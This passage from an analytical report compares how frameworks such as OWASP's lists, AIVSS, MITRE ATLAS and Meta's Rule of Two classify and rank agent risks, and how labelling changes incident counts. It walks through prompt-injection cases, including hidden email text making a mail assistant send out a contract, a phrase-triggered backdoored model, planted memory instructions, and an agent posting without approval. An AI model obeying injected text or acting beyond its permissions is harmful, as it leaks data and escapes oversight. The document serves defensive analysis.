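Critics often complain that such broad headings don't show an engineer what to fix. Google addresses this by pairing its two risks with questions about each part of an agent, so that a team knows where to look for them. For memory, Díaz and colleagues ask how the system keeps one user's information from reaching another. For display, they ask how it checks web addresses the agent has generated, which is relevant to attacks like EchoLeak.

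### Categories on different levels

A harder problem is that lists with a disclosure category tend to put it beside causes of disclosure. The Forum calls prompt injection a core driver of rogue action and warns that attackers can use it to make agents reveal sensitive data. Of the Forum's four concerns, integrity attacks and unsafe configuration are also causes. Rogue action describes what the agent does, so it is closer to a means, and data disclosure is the only concern that is clearly an outcome.

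A single incident can therefore belong under all four headings. Suppose a dishonest vendor trains a model to forward documents when it reads a certain phrase. A firm installs the model in its mail assistant and gives the assistant access to every folder without proper authentication. When an email containing the phrase arrives, the assistant sends the supplier contract to a stranger. The incident involves an integrity attack, an unsafe configuration, a rogue action and a disclosure. Counting it four times inflates the firm's total, but choosing one heading affects which risk looks most common.

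The mixture matters less in a short letter about what deserves attention. Unsafe configuration is worth a separate mention because organizations can correct it themselves, while they may not be able to do much about a poisoned model. The mixture becomes a problem when an organization treats the four concerns as alternatives for funding. Money spent on fixing configuration also reduces disclosure, so the organization would not be choosing between them.

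*AgentDoG* (2026), a paper on a guardrail that diagnoses unsafe behavior, makes a similar objection to earlier classifications. They often list prompt injection alongside unauthorized access, although prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorized access is a way risk shows up in the agent's behavior. The paper proposes giving each incident three labels, for its source, its failure mode and the resulting harm, which correspond closely to cause, means and outcome. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps these three dimensions fixed and adds more specific categories within them for new settings, so that results remain comparable.

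*ATBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, uses the same approach with 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm. The wrong-Maria case fits these categories fairly well. The source is the user's ambiguous request, the failure mode is a tool call with an incorrect parameter, and the harm might be to privacy. The mail theft would have a different source and failure mode but could cause the same harm, so an analyst could find both by searching for that harm.

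Assigning three labels takes more effort than assigning one and requires information a firm may not have soon after an incident. Even a single label can be hard to get right. On examples adapted from other teams' tests, the largest NSFA model scored 91 percent at separating safe from unsafe requests, on a measure that combines missed threats with false alarms. Its average score for naming the right domain was 76 percent, excluding one domain with only two examples. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results on these examples to differences from the training data, but overlap between techniques and goals may also have contributed.

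Separate labels don't guarantee a category for data disclosure either. The harms in *ATBench* include privacy, financial, security and reputational harm. A leaked medical record would clearly count as privacy harm, but a leaked supplier contract with no personal data would more naturally count as financial harm. An analyst looking for every disclosure would still have to search several categories.

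## How prompt injection, tool misuse and data disclosure relate

Prompt injection, tool misuse and data disclosure are often stages of the same event. When the mail assistant sent a supplier contract to a stranger, prompt injection was the cause, tool misuse the means and data disclosure the outcome. A definition of one risk may include the other two. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02*, a software vendor's guide to OWASP's tool misuse category, lists prompt injection as a cause of tool misuse and data exfiltration as a result.

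Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, separate these points more formally for a hospital assistant that can look up patients' records. They divide each attack into preconditions, execution and final impact. An attacker might intercept the messages between a user and the assistant (the precondition), inject a prompt (the execution) and obtain a patient's record (the impact). Prompt injection comes second because their analysis starts earlier, with how the attacker got text into the system. The mail thief needed no such preparation, since anyone can email the employee.

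They assign harm only to the final impact. An attacker who takes over a user's session might alter medical advice or steal records, and the takeover is equally difficult either way. Rating both the takeover and the theft as harmful would count the same damage twice.

Attacks that link several steps can also be more effective than single ones. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios against seven language models. Chained attacks, in which each stage depends on the success of the one before, succeeded 91 to 96 percent of the time, compared with overall rates of 73.5 percent for one common way of connecting tools and about 63 percent for another. This is surprising, because a longer chain has more places to fail. The attacks were simulated and the models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. The results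 are still a reason to test whole sequences, because testing each step separately could underestimate the danger.

### Incidents that break the pattern

Data disclosure can occur without prompt injection, as when the assistant picks the wrong person named Maria. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe a less visible route through a shared cache, a temporary store of recent answers. If the software doesn't check who a stored answer was meant for, one user may receive another patient's details.

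An agent can also contribute to a disclosure without sending the data itself. HackerNoobTips reports that an internal agent at Meta posted a reply on a company forum in March 2026 without human approval. The reply contained bad advice that indirectly exposed company and user data to unauthorized employees for about two hours. A tool that scanned the agent's reply for secrets might have found none.

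In another case, attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits in a breach of Mexican government agencies, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The breach exposed roughly 150 GB of sensitive data. An OWASP report on AI incidents includes the breach, but it isn't evidence that the agencies' own agents leak data.

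Prompt injection can also cause harm without disclosing data. In the hospital example, hidden text in a tampered translation could change the medical advice, and a malicious prompt could trap the system in repeated reasoning until doctors cannot open the records. An injection may fail completely if the model ignores it or the agent lacks the tools to carry it out.

Tool misuse can occur without prompt injection or data disclosure. Galileo describes an AI ordering system that used its authorized tools in a way nobody had anticipated, which led a company to shut it down. OWASP calls this pattern, in which an agent keeps repeating an action, "loop amplification".

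Data disclosure can also come first, reversing the usual order, and make prompt injection and tool misuse possible. Nagaraja and Bahsi list a stolen API key, a code that identifies one program to another, among five preconditions for prompt injection. If the mail assistant's key leaks through a log, a thief could use it to send instructions directly to the assistant and have it delete the firm's invoices. A register that records only the final outcome would list the deleted invoices and omit the leak that the firm needs to fix.

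### The contract theft in each framework

The original mail incident follows the usual sequence, but the frameworks classify it differently. The table includes AIVSS, OWASP's system for scoring the severity of agent risks. The placements are judgments based on each framework's definitions and examples.

| Framework | Likely category | Part of the incident | Other defensible category |
|---|---|---|---|
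| OWASP agentic list | Agent Goal Hijack | Cause | Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| OWASP language-model list | Prompt injection | Cause | Sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency |
| OWASP AIVSS | Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation | Cause | Agentic AI Tool Misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, collection, exfiltration | All three | None |
| Six agencies | Behavior | Cause and means | Privilege |
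| NIST's request | Hostile data | Cause | None |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | Privacy compromise | Outcome | Integrity violation |
| MAESTRO | Data leakage across layers | Outcome | Data operations |
| Frontier Model Forum | Sensitive Data Disclosure | Outcome | Rogue Action |
| Google | Rogue actions | Means | Sensitive data disclosure |
| Cisco | Data Privacy Violations | Outcome | Goal hijacking |
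| Microsoft | Goal hijacking | Cause | Incorrect permissions |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | Prompt Injection & Jailbreak | Cause | Sensitive Information Stealing |
| *ATBench* | Separate labels for source, failure mode and harm | All three | Financial, privacy or security harm |

On OWASP's agentic list, Goal Hijack fits because OWASP puts the similar EchoLeak attack there. But the assistant also used permitted tools harmfully, which fits OWASP's definition of tool misuse. The same choice arises in AIVSS. Calling these categories causes is only approximate, since Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* defines goal hijack as an attacker redirecting an agent's objectives, which is itself an effect of the injected text.

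The top three entries on OWASP's list for language-model applications all apply to the theft. Prompt injection is the cause, sensitive information disclosure is the outcome, and excessive agency, in third place, is closest to the means. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to manipulated output, mainly because it has too many functions, permissions or freedoms.

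The six agencies classify prompt injection as a behavior risk, but their privilege category fits if the assistant needed only the inbox and could also open the contract folder. In that case, Microsoft's incorrect permissions category also applies, because the assistant had access it did not need.

In NIST's taxonomy, the theft fits best under privacy compromise because the attacker's goal was to get the contract, though hijacking the assistant could also count as an integrity violation. Under Cisco's categories, the theft could similarly be classified by what the attacker took or by how the attacker redirected the agent.

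In MAESTRO, the cross-layer entry describes more of the theft than the data operations entry does, because the theft also involved the model and the email tool. The Forum and Google use nearly the same categories, but the Forum's disclosure category explicitly covers cases where an injection causes an agent to reveal data, while Google lists its closest example under rogue actions.

Under *SingGuard-NSFA*, the hidden paragraph is both an injected instruction and an attempt to extract confidential material. *ATBench* avoids that conflict by using three labels, but the type of harm is still debatable. If the contract contains no personal data, financial harm fits better than privacy harm, and a security team might choose security harm.

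### Meta's Rule of Two

Disagreement over the right label matters less if one control can prevent several of these harms. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule based on this idea. It considers whether an agent can:

- process untrustworthy inputs (A);
- access sensitive systems or private data (B);
- change state or communicate externally (C).

Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without approval from a person or another reliable check.

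The rule broadens Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns the theft of private data. Meta adds sensitive systems to B and changes of state to C, so the rule also covers an injected instruction to delete the contract or send phishing messages to the employee's friends. Both the theft and the deletion require hostile text to reach an agent that can access something valuable and act on it.

Meta gives three ways to protect a hypothetical email assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which would keep hostile text out. It could run in a test environment without sensitive data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

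If the firm's mail assistant accepted mail only from trusted senders, this would prevent both the theft and an injected deletion, unless an attacker took over a trusted account. Checking outgoing mail would stop the theft but not the deletion, because deleting a file sends nothing. To reduce both risks this way, the firm would need to check changes as well as messages. It could do so without first deciding whether disclosure or deletion is worse.

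The rule is less useful against accidents, and Meta does not consider it sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. A filter on incoming mail would not have helped in the wrong-Maria case, though a person reading the draft might have noticed the wrong address. But people may approve warnings without reading them, and some background tasks cannot practically wait for approval.

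Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal systems in the same session, provided outside communication is permanently turned off first. This precaution makes sense because hostile text from the web may still be in the model's input. A note stored in long-term memory could carry the same text into a new session. Microsoft's red team used a similar method when it planted a forwarding instruction in an assistant's memory. A firm that starts a new session but keeps the old memory should therefore still count the agent as having property A.

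### OWASP's crosswalk between two lists

An appendix to AIVSS includes a crosswalk that matches the ten entries on OWASP's agentic list to the ten AIVSS scoring categories. OWASP describes the agentic list as "largely based" on the scoring categories, but does not claim that the two sets correspond one to one.

| Agentic list | Primary AIVSS category | Overlapping AIVSS categories |
|---|---|---|
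| Goal hijack | Goal and instruction manipulation | Memory manipulation, critical systems interaction |
| Tool misuse | Tool misuse | Multi-agent exploitation, critical systems interaction |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Access control violation | Identity impersonation, untraceability |
| Supply chain | Supply chain | Tool misuse, multi-agent exploitation |
| Unexpected code execution | Tool misuse | Access control violation, critical systems interaction |
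| Memory poisoning | Memory manipulation | Goal and instruction manipulation, cascading failures |
| Insecure agent communication | Multi-agent exploitation | Access control violation, identity impersonation |
| Cascading failures | Cascading failures | Multi-agent exploitation, memory manipulation |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Identity impersonation | Goal and instruction manipulation, access control violation |
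| Rogue agents | Access control violation | Untraceability, goal and instruction manipulation |

Every agentic entry has one primary match and two overlapping matches. Tool misuse and access control violation are each the primary match for two entries. Critical systems interaction and untraceability are never a primary match. Access control violation appears in five of the ten rows, more than any other scoring category.

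A firm loses information when it uses these matches to convert its incident records. For example, three cases of tool misuse and four of unexpected code execution become seven cases of tool misuse in AIVSS, and nobody could recover the original split from that total.

The crosswalk also omits the link between goal hijack and tool misuse seen in the contract theft. It doesn't list tool misuse as a match for goal hijack, or goal manipulation as a match for tool misuse. Yet TechRepublic describes a chain reaction that starts with goal hijack leading to tool misuse, and the main AIVSS text says the two often overlap. An analyst who relied on the crosswalk alone would miss one of the most common combinations.

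AIVSS has no category for rogue agents. OWASP treats them as "an emergent condition" that arises when access control, traceability and goal enforcement fail. This suits a scoring system, because an engineer can score and repair an excessive permission or a missing log, while "rogue" describes how an agent behaves after such failures. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* similarly describes rogue agents as acting like autonomous insider threats. OWASP's explanation works less well for an agent that has suitable permissions and complete logs but still pursues the wrong goal.

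AIVSS also omits data disclosure, which could be an emergent condition in the same sense because it often results from failures of access control or tool use. The AIVSS entry on tool misuse warns that confidential data may escape through tool responses and logs that no software inspects. But the agentic list includes rogue agents, which also result from other failures, so this alone cannot explain why the list has no heading for data disclosure.

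### How labels change incident counts

Incident databases often give each case several labels. According to Claw Times, an OWASP report on early 2026 mapped eight incidents to both OWASP's agentic list and its language-model list. OWASP used the same two lists in its third-quarter roundup. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an online index with more than 7,000 entries, also maps each one to MITRE ATLAS and a NIST framework.

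Suppose a firm records ten incidents in a year:

| Incident | Prompt injection | Tool misuse | Data disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden email text makes an agent send out a contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A hostile web page makes an agent send out a password | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A customer tricks an agent into repeating a confidential note already in its input | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Hidden text makes an agent delete files | Yes | Yes | No |
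| 5. Hidden text makes an agent send phishing messages | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6. Hidden text biases an agent's summary of a bid | Yes | No | No |
| 7. An agent sends a contract to the wrong Maria | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Shared memory reveals a planned dismissal | No | No | Yes |
| 9. A thief copies a database with an agent's stolen key | No | No | Yes |
| 10. An agent repeats an order in a loop | No | Yes | No |

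Each risk occurs in six incidents, so any difference in the totals below comes from the counting rule. If the firm gives each incident only one label, it must choose between the cause and the outcome when an incident has both. Under "cause first", the firm uses prompt injection if it applies, otherwise tool misuse, and otherwise data disclosure. "Outcome first" reverses that order.

| Counting rule | Prompt injection | Tool misuse | Data disclosure | Total |
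|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label that applies | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| One label, cause first | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| One label, outcome first | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| One point per incident, divided equally among its labels | 3⅙ | 3⅙ | 3⅔ | 10 |

Under "cause first", prompt injection looks three times as common as data disclosure. Under "outcome first", disclosure looks six times as common as injection. Counting every label avoids having to choose one per incident, but the 18 labels still represent only ten incidents. The firm could correctly report that 60 percent of incidents involved injection and 60 percent involved disclosure, but these percentages can't be added because some incidents involved both.

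Dividing the points keeps the total at ten but gives more weight to risks that occur alone. Data disclosure ranks first because it is the only label for two incidents, while each of the others is the only label for one. The points do not measure the harm involved.

The firm can't tell from these totals how much a control would help. Stopping every prompt injection would prevent six incidents but only three of the six disclosures. To work that out, the firm has to keep the labels for each incident, not just the totals.

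The firm must also decide whether to count linked events as one incident or more. If the database key in incident 9 leaked through a log in March and the thief used it in May, the firm could record two disclosures. The count for data disclosure would then rise to seven under "every label" and "outcome first", to three under "cause first", and to 4⅔ if the firm divides the points.

Labeling may affect published rankings too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would fall outside the top ten for language-model applications if OWASP ranked risks by incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. The injection count would also fall if analysts labeled some injection incidents only by their outcome.

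### Can a list rank a cause against an outcome?

Ranking prompt injection against data disclosure by severity is largely meaningless, because an injection does harm mainly through what the agent then does or reveals. An analyst who rates injection by adding up all its possible consequences counts a stolen contract under both injection and disclosure. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoid this double counting by comparing complete attack paths, each with its own final harm.

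A priority list can still help a firm decide where to direct its effort. The firm can reasonably ask whether to spend the next month filtering hostile text or checking outgoing data, even though the first addresses a cause and the second an outcome. In the ten-incident example, if the filter stopped half the injections and the checks stopped two-thirds of the disclosures, the filter would prevent three incidents and the checks four. The firm would also need to compare the costs of the two measures and the harm from each incident.

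The entries also overlap in practice, because following the advice for prompt injection, the top-ranked risk, reduces tool misuse and data disclosure too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends designing systems on the assumption that injected instructions will eventually get through, then limiting what the model can do and where its output can go. In OWASP's announcement of the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity similarly advises limiting what "a fooled agent can reach".

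But even a list that only guides effort has to include the problems a firm might need to fix. A firm working from a list of attacks may overlook the shared memory that revealed a planned dismissal.

People may also rank some risks lower because they come late in a sequence. In a December 2025 survey of AIVSS contributors, untraceability and cascading failures ranked relatively low. OWASP attributes this to their role as "compounding or downstream risks", not to a belief that their impact is low. Data disclosure could rank lower for the same reason, although the practitioners who voted on the language-model list put it second.

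## Ranking risks by expert vote and incident count

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software built on large language models (LLMs) and gives data disclosure its own entry. Its numbers rank the risks, unlike the codes on OWASP's agentic list. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* notes that the 2025 edition presents its risks "in order of criticality".

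Data disclosure ranked sixth in the first edition of OWASP's list, from August 2023. It ranked second in the 2025 edition, released in November 2024, and second again in the third edition, from August 2026. OWASP based the first two editions on expert judgment alone. For the third, it also counted incidents, and the count supported the experts' ranking of disclosure but not their ranking of prompt injection.

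### From sixth place to second

The list grew out of research on language-model security that Steve Wilson collected in the spring of 2023 and summarized with ChatGPT, as he recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*. He gave ChatGPT a few entries from OWASP's list of web vulnerabilities, asked it to draft a similar top ten for language models, and sent the result to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP. Hundreds of experts have contributed to the list since. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared, so disclosure's sixth place in 2023 was an informed guess about what would go wrong.

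In the first edition of OWASP's list, the entry *LLM06* covered applications that reveal confidential details in their output. Its advice to developers, to clean their data so that users' information stayed out of model training, suits a chatbot better than an agent with access to a mailbox.

Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that sensitive information disclosure rose to second place because more organizations had adopted AI and developers often assumed that a model would protect private data by itself. Yet he said sensitive information had repeatedly escaped through model outputs or compromised systems. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* lists health records, legal documents and security credentials among the data at risk, along with a model's training methods and source code.

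Disclosure rose four places even though OWASP had just added two entries that partly overlapped with it, and splitting a category usually lowers its rank. The new entries were system prompt leakage, in seventh place, and vector and embedding weaknesses, in eighth. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Software uses embeddings to search documents by meaning, and attackers can exploit weaknesses in that search to reach sensitive information.

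Infosecurity Magazine reports that disclosure is second in the 2026 edition "for the second year running". Some secondary sources incorrectly say it has been second in all three editions, perhaps confusing it with prompt injection, which has been first in all three.

### The 2026 order

| 2026 place | Entry | 2025 place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
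| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Taiwanese developer's guide to the list, found that OWASP's main page for the project still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on August 12, more than a week after the new one appeared. The 2025 edition ranks disclosure in the same place as the new one but excessive agency three places lower.

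According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP defines sensitive information disclosure as occurring when a system that uses a language model exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data "through an unauthorized channel". Typically, users enter sensitive data by mistake and the model later reveals it to someone else, with no attacker involved.

If "channel" is taken literally, the definition would leave out the case where the mail assistant emails a contract to the wrong Maria. The firm has authorized email, and only the recipient is wrong. OWASP probably doesn't intend to exclude such cases, since its own typical case is also an accident.

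Hidden context exposure, ranked eighth, is the disclosure of material that an application gives the model but does not mean to show the user. According to SC Media, this material includes system prompts, developers' instructions, policy information and tool schemas, which describe the tools a model can call. OWASP tells developers to assume that people will discover all of it. Developers should therefore keep passwords and access tokens out of the hidden context and not rely on it as the only access control.

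Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, explains that OWASP treats this exposure mainly as something that makes other risks worse. For example, an attacker who knows an application's rules can write a more precise injection. The severity ranges from informational to critical, and a leaked credential also counts as sensitive information disclosure. According to Eric, the second-place entry covers the information that leaks, and the eighth-place entry covers one place it often leaks from.

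Data disclosure also appears lower on the list. The ninth entry covers systems in which one customer can infer the contents of another customer's documents. The tenth now covers programs that automatically fetch web addresses found in a model's output, which is how EchoLeak got data out of Copilot. An analyst could therefore file EchoLeak under the first entry for its cause, the second for its outcome, or the tenth for how the data got out. If OWASP counted all these leaks in one category, the number of disclosure incidents could only rise.

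Disclosure's second place is strictly a ranking for LLM applications, and how far it carries over to agents depends on how one interprets the division between OWASP's lists. Invicti reports that OWASP first drew this boundary in 2026. The LLM list applies when a model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model becomes an actor with tools and memory. Mend.io, another security vendor, interprets this to mean that a firm should move to the agentic list once its model can act (*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*). A firm that did so for its mail assistant would move from a list that ranks disclosure second to one that has no heading for it.

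Invicti considers the two lists complementary and says a firm that uses agents needs both. This view fits the lists' contents better, because the third entry on the LLM list, excessive agency, is largely about models with tools and permissions.

### How OWASP used incidents in 2026

The project's leaders collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that they built classifiers to read the records, and that 6,639 of them, about 86 percent, had enough detail to sort. In earlier years, he said, there was not enough data to influence the ranking.

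OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. Its leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. The incidents can still move an entry "by a tier" where they differ greatly from the vote.

That caution seems right, given what the databases contain. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, whether or not anybody has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry in one, although it has no known victims. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while incident data covers what has caused real-world harm. His description of incident data is only partly true here, because the collection includes flaws found by researchers, so the figure of 6,639 is not a count of organizations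 that lost something.

The collection probably also misses many accidental disclosures. Sending a contract to the wrong person is not a product flaw, so it would not belong in a vulnerability database, and the firm has little reason to announce it. The harm database may include a few such cases. Disclosure still ranked high in the count despite this gap.

A count also gives every incident the same weight, however much damage it did. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that limiting a fooled agent to one record instead of a whole database turns "a breach into a log entry". A leak of one record and a leak of the whole database would each add one to the disclosure total if both were listed in a public incident database. Mend.io goes too far when it infers from incident counts that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, because the counts don't include costs.

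Votes can hide serious disagreement. For example, Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs he doubts the high rank of excessive agency, because an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps. The voters may also have commercial interests. Constantin (2026), in an article on the new ranking for the technology news site The Next Web, points out that Wilson, who co-led the project, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, and advises keeping both roles in mind.

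ReversingLabs and Invicti both report the weights, but neither gives the formula for combining votes with incident counts. They also don't say how accurate the classifiers were or whether one incident could count toward several entries. These omissions matter for the ranking of the top two entries.

### Where votes and incidents disagreed

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, though it would have fallen outside the top ten on incident count alone. They ranked misinformation, where a model produces false but believable content, near the bottom, but it rose two places because it ranked near the top by incident count.

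The expert vote and the incident count matched on disclosure. Invicti calls it the one entry where they "fully agree", but later in the same article says they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of Zenity also says this about excessive agency in OWASP's announcement. The vote and the count may be close on both entries.

Agreement between the expert vote and the incident count is better evidence than either alone, but the two are not fully independent. Practitioners who vote have read about the same published flaws that are in OWASP's databases. If leaks make up much of the security news, voters will rank disclosure highly partly because they have read about the incidents being counted.

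### What averaging the ranks would do

Suppose OWASP had averaged each entry's ranks in the vote and the incident count. The agreement between disclosure's two ranks suggests that it came second in both. Prompt injection came first in the vote, and suppose for illustration that it came twelfth in the incident count.

| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Equal weights | 75/25 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
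| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (assumed) | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| Data disclosure | 2 | 2 (assumed) | 2 | 2 |

With OWASP's weights, prompt injection scores 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and disclosure scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2. A lower average means a higher rank, so disclosure would come first.

Disclosure would still rank above prompt injection if their places were somewhat different. If prompt injection had come eleventh on incidents, the best place outside the top ten, its weighted average would be 3.5. Disclosure would have a lower average even if it were third on both measures, which would give it a 3. Prompt injection would have to come fifth on incidents to tie with disclosure's actual average. For prompt injection to stay ahead while twelfth on incidents, with disclosure second, OWASP would have to give the vote more than 10/11 of the weight, or about 91 percent.

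OWASP ranked prompt injection first, so it almost certainly did not average ranks in this way. One possibility is that it combined scores. Ranks throw away the distance between entries, and scores keep it. Suppose that voters gave prompt injection 95 points out of 100 and disclosure 70, while the incident data, converted to the same scale, gave them 5 and 60:

- Prompt injection: 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5
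- Data disclosure: 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 67.5

These scores are invented, but they show how prompt injection could stay first when the vote counts for 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%. With these weights, its lead in the vote must be more than a third of its deficit on incidents. Its 25-point lead is enough, because a third of its 55-point deficit is about 18 points.

Alternatively, the project's leaders may have used judgment at the end. Published descriptions offer support for both possibilities. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and incidents determines every final place, which suggests a formula. Invicti reports that prompt injection stays first mainly because OWASP thinks good defenses explain its low incident count, which suggests that OWASP chose to discount the data for that entry. If a formula alone set the order, OWASP's explanation would help readers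 understand the ranking but would not have affected it.

Whether disclosure ranks first or second therefore depends on the method. For a firm choosing controls, the order would matter less than it seems, because the recommended defenses overlap. Eric read the defenses for all ten entries and found that those for six, including prompt injection and disclosure, rely on limiting access, checking permissions outside the model, and controlling where output goes.

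### Why recorded injections are rare

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work hard to stop injections. Injections may therefore still be dangerous even though few incidents are recorded.

The comparison with misinformation gives this some support. Voters were less worried about misinformation, so firms have probably spent less on preventing it, and it appears often in the incident record. It also makes sense to keep a well-defended risk high on a list meant to guide spending, since a firm that removed its defenses because of a low count would soon suffer the incidents they had been preventing.

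Wilson, however, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them, which should produce more successful attacks. The two statements are compatible if the useful defenses are outside the model, such as restrictions on where an agent can send data. But those restrictions often stop an injection from doing harm without stopping the injection itself.

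A heavily studied risk might also produce more records than a neglected one. Many researchers look for injection flaws, and a vulnerability database records a confirmed flaw even when no attacker has used it. Firms defend against disclosure too, with access controls and software that scans outgoing data, yet disclosure still ranks high on incidents.

A low incident count could mean either that defenses are stopping attacks or that the risk is uncommon. A better test would use firms' private records of blocked attempts, or compare the number of successful attacks at well-defended and poorly defended firms. If OWASP is right that defenses keep the count low, poorly defended firms should have many more successful attacks.

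An alternative explanation is that the databases do include injections but label them as something else. The title of EchoLeak's official record calls it an information-disclosure flaw, while the description mentions command injection. A classifier that gave each incident one label based on its title would count EchoLeak only as disclosure. The labeling rule can change the counts considerably. In the earlier example of ten incidents, six involved injection, but only one was labeled that way when the firm classified incidents by outcome.

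An example in OWASP's prompt injection entry shows how this kind of filing could happen. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column on the new edition by the Japanese technology company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes the example. An attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and a user's model reads it and acts with that user's access rights. The results can include stolen code repositories, copied databases and altered settings in a programmer's software. Someone who reports a stolen repository or copied database will probably write about the stolen data, and may not know how the attacker got in.

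The 2026 edition also contains a diagram that separates causes from outcomes. Eric describes it as having three rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and three final impacts at the center. The amplifiers are hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, excessive agency and improper output handling. Of the remaining six risks, prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are presumably the ways in, and disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation are presumably the impacts.

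If people tend to file incidents by outcome, entries that describe an impact should rank higher by incident count than by expert vote, and entries that describe a way into the system should rank lower. Prompt injection and misinformation both fit this pattern. Disclosure is weak evidence either way because it was already second in the vote and had almost no room to rise. Unbounded consumption, in which a system uses far more computing resources than it should, fits less well because Mend.io attributes its four-place rise to the practitioners' vote, not to the incidents. The pattern is suggestive, but the defense effect explains prompt injection and misinformation equally well.

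Anyone with the 6,639 records could test the rival explanation fairly easily by taking a random sample of the incidents filed under disclosure and excessive agency and counting how many began with injected text. If a third did, the low count for prompt injection would mostly reflect how incidents were filed, but if almost none did, OWASP's explanation would look stronger. Allowing several labels per incident would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a classifier can't label an injection that is missing from the original report.

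Both explanations may be partly true, but neither gives much reason to rank disclosure lower. If defenders stop many injections, they also stop the leaks those injections would have caused, so disclosure is undercounted too. If databases file injections under their outcome, the leaks they count still happened, but the best response changes, because a firm might reduce disclosure most by dealing with the hostile text that starts it.

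### A survey without disclosure on the ballot

The December 2025 survey of AIVSS contributors also ranked agent risks by vote, and access control violation came first. Contributors could not vote for data disclosure because it is not one of the ten AIVSS categories the survey used.

This survey therefore doesn't contradict the LLM list. Contributors who considered leaks the worst thing an agent can do had no option to vote for them. Some may have chosen access control violation because they were worried about leaks, since an agent that can open files it should not see is more likely to reveal them. Others may have chosen it because they were worried about fraudulent payments or deleted records, and the vote totals don't distinguish between the two groups.

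Even among the ten categories offered, the order is weak evidence because the average scores spanned only 31 percent of the available range. On a scale from 1 to 10, for example, the highest and lowest averages would be about 2.8 points apart. Ten categories spaced evenly across that gap would each be only about 0.3 points from the next, so a few more voters could easily change the order of neighboring categories.

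The spread in average scores may be narrow because the contributors agreed that all ten risks are serious and scored them similarly, or because they disagreed strongly and their high and low scores averaged out. A firm could reasonably treat the ten risks alike in the first case, but in the second the right priorities might depend on what kind of agent each contributor had in mind.

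## Ranking risks by severity score

A severity score rates one flaw in one system, so a security team can rank its own problems without polling experts or waiting for incidents. The standard score for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. OWASP's AIVSS takes a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Under CVSS, a flaw that only leaks data scores somewhat lower than one that also lets an attacker alter the system, but the AIVSS adjustment removes most of that difference.

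### How CVSS scores a leak

The current specification is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) from FIRST, a non-profit that supports teams responding to computer security incidents. The system gives each flaw a base score that depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much harm follows.

An analyst rates how easy a flaw is to exploit by asking where the attacker must be, what defenses they must get around, whether they need an account, and whether another person must do something for the attack to work. The analyst rates harm by marking the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, first for the flawed system and then for any other systems the attack reaches.

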